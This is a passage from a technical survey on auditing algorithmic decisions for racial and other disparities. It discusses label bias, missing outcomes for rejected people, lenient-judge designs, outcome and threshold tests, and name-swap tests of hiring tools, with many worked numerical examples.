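To estimate how much the bias mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working algorithm would probably raise the share less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict.

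They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

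The Black share of the highest-risk patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed how much the choice of outcome mattered, because each model was reasonably good at finding patients who ranked high on the other two outcomes.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

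The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) uses a statistical test to examine whether reducing the disparity in the same setting requires a less accurate algorithm. It finds that a different algorithm could reduce the disparity without predicting health any less accurately. Whether fairness appears to require less accuracy also depends on the outcome, because the test no longer supports that finding when accuracy means predicting cost.

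### When more covariates make the score worse

Both New York teams gave their models nearly all the information on record, which is sensible when the recorded outcome measures what it should. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that doing so can make a model worse when the outcome is biased.

Their example is a model that predicts future arrests as a stand-in for future crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because offenses there are more likely to lead to arrest. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again because of the heavier policing. Adding neighborhood to the model therefore improves its predictions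 of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Y be the recorded outcome, Y* the outcome that matters, W the extra characteristic and Z the other covariates. If the forecast is linear in W, leaving W out gives a forecast of Y* that is at least as accurate whenever

Cov(W, Y | Z) and Cov(W, Y* | Z) have opposite signs.

If the recorded outcome differs from the real one only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps, as one would expect.

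An auditor can calculate the first covariance but usually has to guess the sign of the second. Even with records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who went on to offend, because nobody observes all crime. An auditor who suspects that enforcement or access to services affects the recorded outcome could fit the score with and without the characteristics most closely tied to those factors. A large change in the gap would be a warning, but it would not show which score was better.

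Another approach is to model how the recorded outcome differs from the real one. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) does this for diabetes, which often goes undiagnosed in people without health insurance. Ordinary regressions trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and adding insurance status made their predictions worse. A model in which the threshold for a diagnosis depended on insurance was well calibrated and predicted diabetes better. This model needed prior knowledge of how strongly insurance affects diagnosis, and the researchers could confirm the improvement only because their data also showed who really had diabetes.

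Coston offers a check that does not require the real outcome. It compares how well an algorithm predicts an acceptable outcome, such as later grades, with how well it predicts something it should not predict, such as race. In an admissions example, the test showed that the algorithm predicted acceptable outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race. Coston treats such a failure as inconclusive. A pass is also limited evidence, because a score can predict grades much better than it predicts race and still understate one group's merit by 10 points.

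### Special education, where nobody records need

The special education study by Souto-Maior and colleagues concerns a decision for which the right outcome is not on record at all. Let A indicate whether a student receives services, C = 1 a Black student and C = 0 a White one, and D the student's disability-related need. The comparison that federal law calls for is

E[A | C = 1, D = d] − E[A | C = 0, D = d].

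This like-for-like gap compares people with the same need rather than the same prognostic score. Since D is not recorded, researchers usually regress A on race, socioeconomic status (S) and test scores (T) instead. But test scores also reflect opportunity to learn, which the law excludes from need.

Souto-Maior and colleagues show that, if race has no other link to services once need is known, the error in the usual regression is

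bias = k × Cov(C̃, r) / Var(C̃).

Here k is the effect of need on receiving services, r is the part of need that S and T do not predict, and C̃ is the part of group membership that they do not predict. The fraction is the difference in need between Black and White students with the same socioeconomic status and test scores. If that difference is zero, the regression gives the right answer.

It would be zero in practice only if need accounted for the whole test-score gap that remains after adjusting for socioeconomic status. In one national sample, that gap was 0.50 standard deviations in fifth-grade mathematics. Students with disabilities score about 1.2 standard deviations below other students in reading. If the difference in mathematics is similar, the share of students with disabilities would have to be about 42 percentage points higher among Black students (0.50/1.2). The actual difference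 in the share receiving services in 2022–23 was 3.3 points (18.9% against 15.6%).

#### The simulations

To see how large the bias could be, Souto-Maior and colleagues simulated students whose need was unrelated to race and who received services according to need alone. The correct gap was therefore zero. In the baseline version, 25% of students were Black, 15% had a disability, and Black students' socioeconomic status was one unit lower on average. Opportunity (O), test scores and services followed

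O = 0.7S − 0.5C + noise

T = O − D + noise

A = constant + D + noise,

where each noise term had a standard deviation of 1. The researchers drew 500 samples of 20,000 students. Regressions that adjusted for true need gave a gap close to zero, while the usual regression gave about −0.03, which they read as Black students being 3 percentage points less likely to receive services.

A short calculation gives the same figure. On average, a Black student has 0.5 units less opportunity than a White student of the same socioeconomic status. If their test scores are equal, luck or a lower chance of having a disability must have made up the difference. The regression divides the 0.5 units between these two in proportion to their variances. Need has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, and the noise terms in opportunity and test scores have a variance of 1 each, so need accounts for 0.1275/2.1275, or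 6%, of the difference. The bias is therefore −0.06 × 0.5 = −0.03.

Souto-Maior and colleagues varied six of the settings one at a time. Across the range they considered plausible, the bias was usually between −0.02 and −0.04. It nearly disappeared when Black and White students of the same socioeconomic status had equal opportunity, or when disability did not affect test scores. More precise tests increased the bias, because luck could then account for less of the 0.5 units. Changing the racial gap in socioeconomic status barely affected it.

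These figures are similar in size to published estimates of under-representation, but the two are only loosely comparable. The simulated A is a continuous index, and having a disability raises it by one unit. If a disability raised the chance of receiving services by 60 percentage points instead of 100, the same formula would give a bias of 1.8 points. The Florida estimates the researchers use for comparison, −3.4 points in kindergarten and −2.3 in fourth grade, adjust for characteristics on birth records but not for test scores, so a bias that comes from adjusting for test scores cannot explain them.

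In an appendix, Souto-Maior and colleagues let need depend on socioeconomic status, which they now measure with error, and report that the bias can grow. In the cases they plot, however, need rises with socioeconomic status. If poverty instead increases need, for example through exposure to lead paint, Black students would tend to have more need than White students with the same recorded status. That would push the estimate the other way and could shrink or even reverse the bias.

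#### Why the robustness checks looked reassuring

E-values in the simulations ranged from about 1.2 to 1.45 and tended to be highest where the bias was largest. This pattern was almost inevitable because the true gap was zero. The whole estimate was therefore bias, and a larger estimate always takes a stronger unrecorded factor to explain away. None of these E-values is very high, so a careful reader might not have found them reassuring.

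Oster bounds were more misleading. They measure how strongly unrecorded factors would have to be related to race, relative to the recorded ones, to reduce the estimate to zero. In several simulations, the relationship would have to be a little over three times as strong, and in some more than 20 times. These values had no simple relationship to the size of the bias.

### Which of these lessons apply to a prognostic score

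The bias that test scores caused in these simulations mainly affects conventional controls. Suppose an auditor had an accurate record of need for a representative sample of students, and used it to fit a model that predicts need from race, socioeconomic status and test scores. In that model, a low test score would indicate less need for a Black student than for a White one. Comparing students with equal predicted need would then correctly show no gap.

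That correction depends on including race. In the baseline simulation, a linear score based only on socioeconomic status and test scores would leave a gap of about −2.5 points, which is most of the original bias. An auditor may still have good reason to leave race out, as the enrollment study did, but then has to check that the remaining inputs mean the same thing for both groups.

The problem of an unrecorded target applies fully to prognostic scores. If the auditor trained the score on schools' own disability classifications, the audit would compare schools' decisions with themselves. Souto-Maior and colleagues suggest combining teacher ratings, behavior scales, early developmental assessments and clinical diagnoses. Some of these measures may be biased too. The researchers cite an experiment in which teachers were more likely to recommend evaluating White students for academic disabilities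 and Black students for behavioral problems.

The warning about robustness checks also applies here. If there is no true gap and a biased outcome creates a false one, more bias would make the false finding look more secure. In the earlier example of the average-error bound with a fixed slope, an epsilon of 0.025 could erase a 5-point gap, but erasing a 10-point gap would take 0.05.

### Outcomes that the decision changes

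The institution under audit can also affect the outcome itself. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, give the example of a bank that approves loans with one model and sets interest rates with another. Higher rates make loans harder to repay. If the second model sets higher rates for one group, that group will default more often, and the bank's records will seem to justify approving fewer loans for that group.

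Suppose applicants in both groups would repay 90% of the time at an interest rate of 8% and 80% of the time at 14%. The bank charges group 0 the lower rate and group 1 the higher one. It approves each applicant with a probability equal to their recorded chance of repaying, so it approves 90% of group 0 and 80% of group 1. An auditor who uses the repayment records finds that approvals match the scores exactly and finds no unequal treatment. If the score described repayment at 8% for everyone, all applicants would have R = 0.9, and the auditor would find a 10-point gap in approval rates.

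Leaving group membership out of the score may not solve this, because the bank may set rates using an applicant's address, which can carry much of the same information. A better solution is to include the interest rate in the repayment model and score everyone at the same rate. This requires some borrowers in each group to have paid rates near the chosen one. It also requires a version of ignorability for the rate, meaning that among borrowers with the same recorded covariates, the rate is associated with repayment only because it affects repayment.

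That second condition is doubtful, since lenders charge more to people they consider risky. If the bank knew something about those borrowers that the auditor does not, the model would treat defaults that would have happened anyway as effects of the interest rate. It would overestimate how well group 1 would repay at 8% and so overstate the gap. Randomly varying the rates offered to similar borrowers would avoid this problem.

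Fawkes and colleagues examined benchmark datasets commonly used to test fairness methods. They judged that 69% used a flawed stand-in for the real outcome and that in 85% the institution had other policies that could affect the outcome. About 60% had both problems and were also missing outcomes or people. They then calculated how far such biases could move common fairness measures, using only data on group, outcome and prediction. Even modest biases often made the range of possible values too wide to be useful.

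Comparisons of selection rates were the least sensitive to errors in the recorded outcome, and measures that relied more heavily on the outcome were more sensitive. The raw gap is less exposed to these errors because it ignores whether people would have succeeded, so its lower exposure is no reason to return to it. The like-for-like gap was not tested, but it depends on the outcome for every score, so an auditor should expect it to be similarly sensitive.

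## Other sources of evidence on people the system rejected

An auditor who has only the system's own records must guess how the rejected people would have fared, or set bounds on the guess. Better evidence sometimes exists because the operator accepted a few of those people anyway, a more lenient decision-maker handled similar cases, or records survive from before the system existed.

### Approving some rejected people at random

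The operator can accept a random sample of the people its system would reject and record their outcomes. Suppose a lender's system would reject 10,000 applicants in each group, and the lender approves a random 2% of them anyway. It then has 200 loans per group from which to estimate how often the others would have repaid. If half of these borrowers repay, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The auditor doesn't need to assume ignorability, because the lender chose these borrowers at random. But the lender must offer the loans on its usual terms, and loan officers must not be able to veto the applicants they consider riskiest.

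In the earlier bank-balance example, random loans would show that rejected applicants repay 60% of the time, not the 90% that the auditor's score implied. The auditor still couldn't see anyone's bank balance, so the score would remain too coarse to separate strong applicants from weak ones. But computing the average-error bound otherwise requires a search over possible average scores for each group's rejected members, and the random loans would provide an estimate of those averages, leaving only the spread of the scores uncertain.

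*Testing discrimination in practice* notes that experiments with random decisions are rare and raise ethical concerns. A borrower who defaults on a randomly approved loan is worse off for having received it, and releasing people from jail at random can endanger others. A lender could limit the harm by giving applicants just below the cutoff a higher chance of random approval than those far below it. It would then weight each approved applicant by the inverse of their chance of approval. The chapter also points out that a system with no past data has to experiment anyway, so its early records may already contain the data an auditor needs.

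### Cases that reach a lenient judge

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used this variation to estimate how many defendants of each race would miss court or be arrested for a new crime if released.

Random assignment gives every judge a comparable set of defendants, so a judge who released everyone would show the misconduct rate among all defendants. No judge does this, so researchers extrapolate from the most lenient ones. Suppose 30% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 70% of defendants, and 34% do when judges release 90%. A straight line through these points gives an estimate of 36% at a release rate of 100%.

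The extrapolated line could be wrong, but not by much. Among judges who release 90% of defendants, 34% of those released commit misconduct, which is 30.6% of everyone assigned to these judges (0.9 × 0.34). The detained 10% could add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the misconduct rate if everyone were released is between 30.6% and 40.6%, whatever the shape of the curve. If the most lenient judge released only 60%, this range would be 40 points wide, and the estimate would depend much more on the extrapolation.

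The data covered 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and 268 judges. The extrapolated misconduct rates were 34.6% for White defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. The release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for White defendants than for Black defendants, and Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, to disparate impact. Controlling for criminal history, type of crime and similar characteristics would have reduced the 4.2 points by 0.7, a reduction they treat as included-variable bias. By their most conservative estimate, 87% of judges made decisions with some disparate impact.

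The same researchers, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, had already applied the approach to an algorithm in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021). They trained boosted decision trees on the New York records to predict misconduct, without using race or gender, and had the algorithm recommend release for everyone whose predicted risk was below a cutoff. Besides each group's average misconduct rate, they needed the share of each group that the algorithm would release and that would commit misconduct. They estimated that share by the same extrapolation.

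At the city's actual release rate of 73%, the algorithm's release rate was 10.4 percentage points higher for White defendants than for Black defendants. Between defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 points. Most of that gap came from defendants who would commit misconduct. The published averages imply that the algorithm would release 65% of White defendants and 49% of Black defendants in this group. Using only the defendants whom judges had released gave an estimate 1.2 points lower, so missing outcomes had little effect here.

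These are not like-for-like gaps in the sense used for frisks and enrollment. "The same misconduct potential" means the same eventual outcome, not the same chance of it beforehand. The measure is a weighted average of gaps in error rates,

Δ = (1 − μ) × (gap among people who would not commit misconduct) + μ × (gap among people who would),

where μ is the overall misconduct rate. It therefore picks up inframarginality. In the first lending example, where the raw gap was 15 points and the gap at equal scores was zero, this measure gives 13.5 points if the groups are the same size.

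Arnold and colleagues include such differences on purpose because they want to capture both prejudice and accurate statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses true differences in average risk between groups. Someone who thinks it is fair to hold judges responsible only for what they could have known will prefer to compare people with equal chances.

The misconduct rates are useful to such a person too. In the linear regression used for frisks, the gap equals the difference in selection rates minus the slope times the difference in mean scores. Here the selection rates differ by 6.8 points and the mean scores by 9.0, so judges would show no gap at equal risk if their release rates fell by about three-quarters of a point for every extra point of risk. Checking whether they did would require individual risk scores, which the method avoids estimating.

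Arnold and colleagues suggest using the method wherever an institution assigns cases quasi-randomly to police officers, employers, benefits examiners or doctors. A fully automated system has no human decision-makers who differ in leniency, but an operator can create the same kind of variation by testing two versions with different cutoffs on randomly chosen applicants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later used judge assignment in the New York data to build algorithms that removed the disparity, by their measure, and also predicted misconduct more accurately (*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, 2025).

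### Natural experiments at a cutoff

A fixed cutoff accepts some people and rejects others who are almost identical to them. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) extends this idea from a single score to algorithms with many inputs, where it is hard to tell who is near the boundary.

Narita and Yata take each person's inputs, simulate many people with slightly different inputs, and run the algorithm on all of them. The share selected is the person's approximate propensity score, which is 0 or 1 for anyone far from the boundary between selection and rejection. Suppose a lender requires both a minimum credit score and a minimum income. An applicant exactly at the credit cutoff with an income well above the minimum has a propensity score of one half, and an applicant exactly at both cutoffs has a propensity score of one quarter. Narita and Yata prove that an analyst can learn causal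 effects from the data only where the propensity score is strictly between 0 and 1. The analyst has to know the algorithm well enough to run it.

If the system makes the final decision on loans, an auditor can't compare repayment on the two sides of the cutoff, because nobody just below it has a repayment record. The auditor learns more when the system only advises loan officers. Suppose the officers approve 80% of applicants just above the cutoff and 50% of those just below it. Of all applicants just above, 64% borrow and repay, compared with 38% just below. The advice changed the decision for 30% of these applicants, and they account for the 26-point difference in repayment, so 26/30, or 87%, of them repaid.

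Doing this calculation separately for each group would show whether the applicants whose approval depended on the advice were equally good risks across groups. It assumes that the advice affects repayment only through the decision, and that no officer approves someone because the system advised against it.

Narita and Yata studied a formula that the US government used during the COVID-19 pandemic to decide which hospitals could receive relief money. Eligibility raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. In a simple regression, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. After controlling for the approximate propensity score, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million, which Narita and Yata read as little or no effect. The simple regression's estimate reflected differences between hospitals rather than an effect of the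 money. Their result concerns hospitals near the eligibility boundary, and an audit done this way would have the same restriction, so it could not show how an applicant 100 points below a credit cutoff would have repaid.

### Outcomes from before selection began

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) use records from before a new benefit or treatment was available to learn what happens to people without it. They then ask what share of the people who most needed a treatment received it, meaning those who would suffer the bad outcome, such as death, if untreated.

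Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived untreated, so between 40 and 50 of them needed treatment. The treatment rate among patients who needed it is therefore between 40/90 (44%) and 50/90 (56%), whichever patients the doctors chose.

The range is usually wider. If 60 of 200 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 60, they could have treated all of the patients who needed it or none of them, so the range is 0% to 100%. Recorded characteristics help narrow the range. Suppose 100 of these patients are old, of whom 50 would die without treatment and 10 are treated, and the other 100 are young, of whom 10 would die without treatment and 50 are treated. At most 10 old patients and 10 young patients who needed treatment can have received it, so the rate is at most 20/60, or 33%.

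These bounds place no limit on unrecorded factors, but they require the two periods to be comparable. Patients with the same recorded characteristics must face the same risk without treatment in both periods, and the patients in each group who need treatment must have the same mix of those characteristics in both periods. A new virus variant or a vaccine could violate either condition.

Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using US records on high-risk outpatients. With no limit on confounding, the bounds were useless, because few patients would have died and doctors treated more patients than that. The researchers then assumed that

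1/γ ≤ Pr(treated | would die) / Pr(treated | would survive) ≤ γ

among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and tried different values of the limit γ. The treatment rate among needy Black patients was lower than among needy White patients for limits up to 1.11, and lower than among needy Asian patients for limits up to 1.21.

For comparison, they left diabetes out of the recorded characteristics and found that having the disease changed a patient's predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that only an unrecorded factor more influential than diabetes could explain the disparities.

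That is a small margin for the comparison with White patients. In the worked cell from the binary-factor model, where a hidden factor tripled the odds of both selection and success, the system selected 32.7% of the people who would succeed and 26.7% of those who would not, a ratio of 1.22. A factor at the limit used in both New York studies could therefore overturn the Black–White finding, and doctors may well learn about a factor that strong by talking to a patient.

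Records without selection also help an equal-score audit. If a lender once approved everyone, an auditor can fit the prognostic score to data from that period and avoid extrapolating to rejected people. The score would still miss information available to the system but not to the auditor, but it would be right on average for applicants with the same covariates, provided that repayment patterns have not changed.

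### Bounds that use no new outcomes

Many auditors will have none of these sources. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, instead limit how far the average outcome of unselected people can differ from that of selected people with the same recorded covariates. In the worked cell, the system selects 30% of people and 60% of those succeed. If rejected people are no better than selected ones and at most 20 points worse, the average chance of success in the cell is between

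0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 and 0.60.

An auditor can set the limit cell by cell, using knowledge of the institution or another research design. Data on lenient judges, for example, could show how much worse the marginal cases are. Rambachan and colleagues recommend reporting the resulting ranges for both predicted risks and measures of an algorithm's predictive performance. Unlike a single epsilon for everyone, cell-by-cell limits prevent the whole error from falling on a few people, but the auditor has more limits to defend.

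Under a fixed rule, the auditor cannot do this calculation in cells where no one was selected, and so needs something like the smoothness assumption of Ben-Michael and colleagues. They use the ranges this assumption gives to search for a "safe" replacement rule, which departs from the existing rule only where even the worst case would be an improvement.

For the Dane County risk tool, the answer depended on how bad a new violent crime is compared with the burden of classifying someone as dangerous. The court could safely classify more defendants as low-risk if such a crime is given a fairly low weight, but the method keeps the existing rule if the weight is high. An auditor who wants to prove that the tool rejects people needlessly would therefore have to defend a value judgment as well as the smoothness limit.

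### A second opinion on each case

For some decisions, an expert can judge what the right answer was without waiting for an outcome. US health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before giving a treatment. Anterior, which sells software for this work, uses language models to compare a patient's records with the insurer's guidelines. The system recommends either approving the request or escalating it to a human reviewer, and never recommends denial.

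*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compares the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 cases under 27 guidelines. It counts false approvals and unnecessary escalations as errors. Nurses reviewed the cases the system would have escalated as well as those it would have approved, so the comparison covers patients it would not have approved. Anterior decided in advance to accept a difference in error rates of up to 5 percentage points.

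| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Lower and higher income (by type of insurance) | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Non-White and White | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

Patients' documents stated race in only 13% of cases. The interval for race just fit within the tolerance, but the test had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. After the researchers adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic, every interval for race extended beyond 5 points in at least one direction. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly call the result for race inconclusive.

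The other results are precise, but the tolerance is generous. With error rates of about 6%, a group could suffer almost twice as many errors as another and still pass. Equal error rates can also hide unequal treatment, because the two kinds of error push in opposite directions:

system's approval rate = nurses' approval rate + false approvals − unnecessary escalations.

If all the errors for women were unnecessary escalations and all those for men were false approvals, the system would widen the gap in approval rates by 12 points relative to the nurses' decisions. The combined error rates in the table would be the same. An auditor should therefore compare each type of error separately.

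The method also depends on how the nurses make their decisions. If they apply the guidelines more strictly to one group, their decisions have the same defect as a biased performance review. If they could see the system's recommendation before deciding, some of their agreement with it may be deference. An operator can avoid this by having reviewers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output.

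### Success rates among the selected

An outcome test uses only recorded outcomes, while the methods above all try to fill in missing ones. The economist Gary Becker proposed it as a way around omitted variables. If borrowers from one group repay more often than other borrowers, the lender has presumably held that group to a higher standard. The auditor needs no covariates, only each group's success rate among selected people.

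The test can mislead because it averages over everyone selected, including people far above the cutoff, a problem called inframarginality. In the earlier example, the bank applied the same 90% cutoff to both groups, but the test would wrongly suggest that it discriminated against Black borrowers because they repaid more often than White borrowers.

In the enrollment data, Black students' odds of enrolling were 0.70 times those of equally prepared White students. An outcome test would nevertheless suggest that schools hold Black students to a lower standard, because among students who took an AP mathematics exam, 64% of White students and 40% of Black students passed, according to Souto-Maior and Shroff.

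Both can be true. Suppose everyone who enrolls takes the exam, and students are either well prepared, with a 90% chance of passing, or poorly prepared, with a 20% chance.

| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are well prepared | 38% | 12% |
| Enrollment rate if well prepared | 40% | 31.8% |
| Enrollment rate if poorly prepared | 14.5% | 10.6% |
| Overall enrollment rate | 24% | 13% |
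| Pass rate | 64% | 40% |

At each level of preparation, Black students have 0.70 times the odds of enrolling. The last two rows still match the real figures because most of the Black students who enroll come from the much larger group of poorly prepared students.

The match doesn't prove the gap is real, because the same rates can arise when schools treat equally prepared students identically. Suppose well-prepared students of both races enroll 60% of the time, poorly prepared ones enroll 20% of the time, and a third type of student never enrolls. If these three types make up 25%, 45% and 30% of White students and 6%, 46% and 48% of Black students, the enrollment and pass rates are again about 24% and 64% for White students and 13% and 40% for Black students. The pass rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so the finding of unequal enrollment rests on the estimated scores.

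One remedy, the threshold test, jointly estimates each group's score distribution and cutoff. Jung and colleagues report that it has been useful in studies of traffic stops, including one in North Carolina where inframarginality had probably made the outcome test misleading. But they object that its results depend partly on the assumed form of the model, and that few practitioners have the training to use it.

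### Combining selection rates with success rates

Gaebler and Goel (2025) offer a simpler remedy in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*. Their combined test indicates discrimination against a group only if its members are selected less often and, once selected, succeed more often. For burdens such as police searches, it indicates discrimination only if the group is searched more often and those searches succeed less often.

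Suppose everyone faces the same cutoff, but one group's scores tend to be higher. That group has a higher selection rate because more of its members clear the cutoff, and a higher success rate because those who do are, on average, further above it. Its success rate suggests bias against it, while its selection rate suggests bias in its favor. Raising a group's cutoff lowers its selection rate and raises its success rate. A group with the lower selection rate and the higher success rate must therefore have the higher cutoff.

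"Tend to be higher" has an exact meaning here. As the score r rises, the share of people at that score who belong to group 1,

Pr(C = 1 | R = r),

must either never fall or never rise. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It usually holds if the system can distinguish good risks from bad ones about equally well in both groups. The theorem also requires accurate outcomes and deciders who use a cutoff within each group, although a more general version allows decisions that become gradually more likely as the score rises.

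The test can fail if one group is much easier to judge. Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint describes a lender that applies the same 50% cutoff to everyone. It approves 50% of the first group and 38% of the second, and 62% of approved borrowers in the first group repay, compared with 67% in the second. The second group's lower approval rate and higher repayment rate both suggest bias against it, but the only difference between the groups is that the second group's scores are more spread out. This is a serious concern for AI systems, which may have much more information about one group than another.

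The researchers checked the condition with estimated scores from online lending, bail decisions, police searches and law school admissions, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on those scores, the combined test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often misidentified which group the decider favored. As usual, outcomes were missing for some people and some of the deciders' information was unrecorded, so the check is encouraging but not conclusive.

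They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination in searches of Black people by 33 agencies and of Hispanic people by 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. By contrast, the ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people.

In the enrollment data, Black students have both the lower enrollment rate and the lower pass rate, so the combined test is inconclusive. This result is correct because two populations with opposite explanations can have the same rates. The test also doesn't estimate the size of a disparity, so it cannot replace a like-for-like gap.

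Still, Gaebler and Goel's test suits an auditor who has little data about a deployed system, because it needs only two rates per group. It can also detect a system that applies one cutoff to a faulty score, because Gaebler and Goel define a double standard by people's true chances. A bank that consistently underestimates one group's chances of repaying therefore counts as holding that group to a higher cutoff, even if nobody intended it.

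The theorem's guarantee applies to unadjusted selection rates. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts the test to decisions on research papers, first adjusts the rates for a few covariates and therefore does not claim the guarantee. It also has no direct measure of a paper's quality, so it uses five later scholarly outcomes as proxies.

### Re-running the system with only the group changed

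An auditor with access to the system can submit the same application twice, changing only a detail that signals group membership. For example, the auditor might give a hiring tool the same résumé under a name common among White Americans and then under a name common among Black Americans. This test doesn't require outcome data, so the auditor can run it as easily on rejected applicants as on selected ones.

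The method comes from experiments on people. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes one in which Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman trained 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships, using the same script and wearing similar clothes. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men. The researchers had to control every gesture, and each dealer could see each tester only once. Software is easier to test because the auditor can hold everything except the attribute being tested exactly constant.

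If the tool is built on a language model whose output varies from run to run, the auditor has to repeat the runs. Suppose the tool recommends 30% of 1,000 résumés under one set of names and 25% under the other. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 5-point difference would have a standard error of about 2 points. Using the same résumés in both sets usually makes the estimate more precise.

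The difference is harder to interpret, because a name may suggest social class as well as race, or may be unfamiliar. Researchers have debated this since the first résumé experiments, and a language model trained on human writing could respond to any of these. The auditor also has to decide whether to change other details, such as the applicant's address and college. Keeping them the same removes much of what distinguishes the groups in practice, but changing them requires the auditor to decide which differences to treat as part of race.

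Even a perfect version of the experiment would miss a disparity like the one in *Griggs*, which arose through the diploma requirement rather than direct use of race. Arnold and colleagues make the same objection to similar experiments on human decision-makers.

Conversely, suppose a bail tool recommends release for anyone with at most a 30% risk of misconduct, and women have a lower risk than men with the same criminal record. For one such record, the true risk is 28% for a woman and 34% for a man. If the tool uses gender in its predictions, it will recommend releasing the woman and detaining the man. An auditor concerned with disparate treatment would object because changing only the person's gender changes the decision. An equal-score audit would find no gap because the tool treats men and women with equal risk alike.
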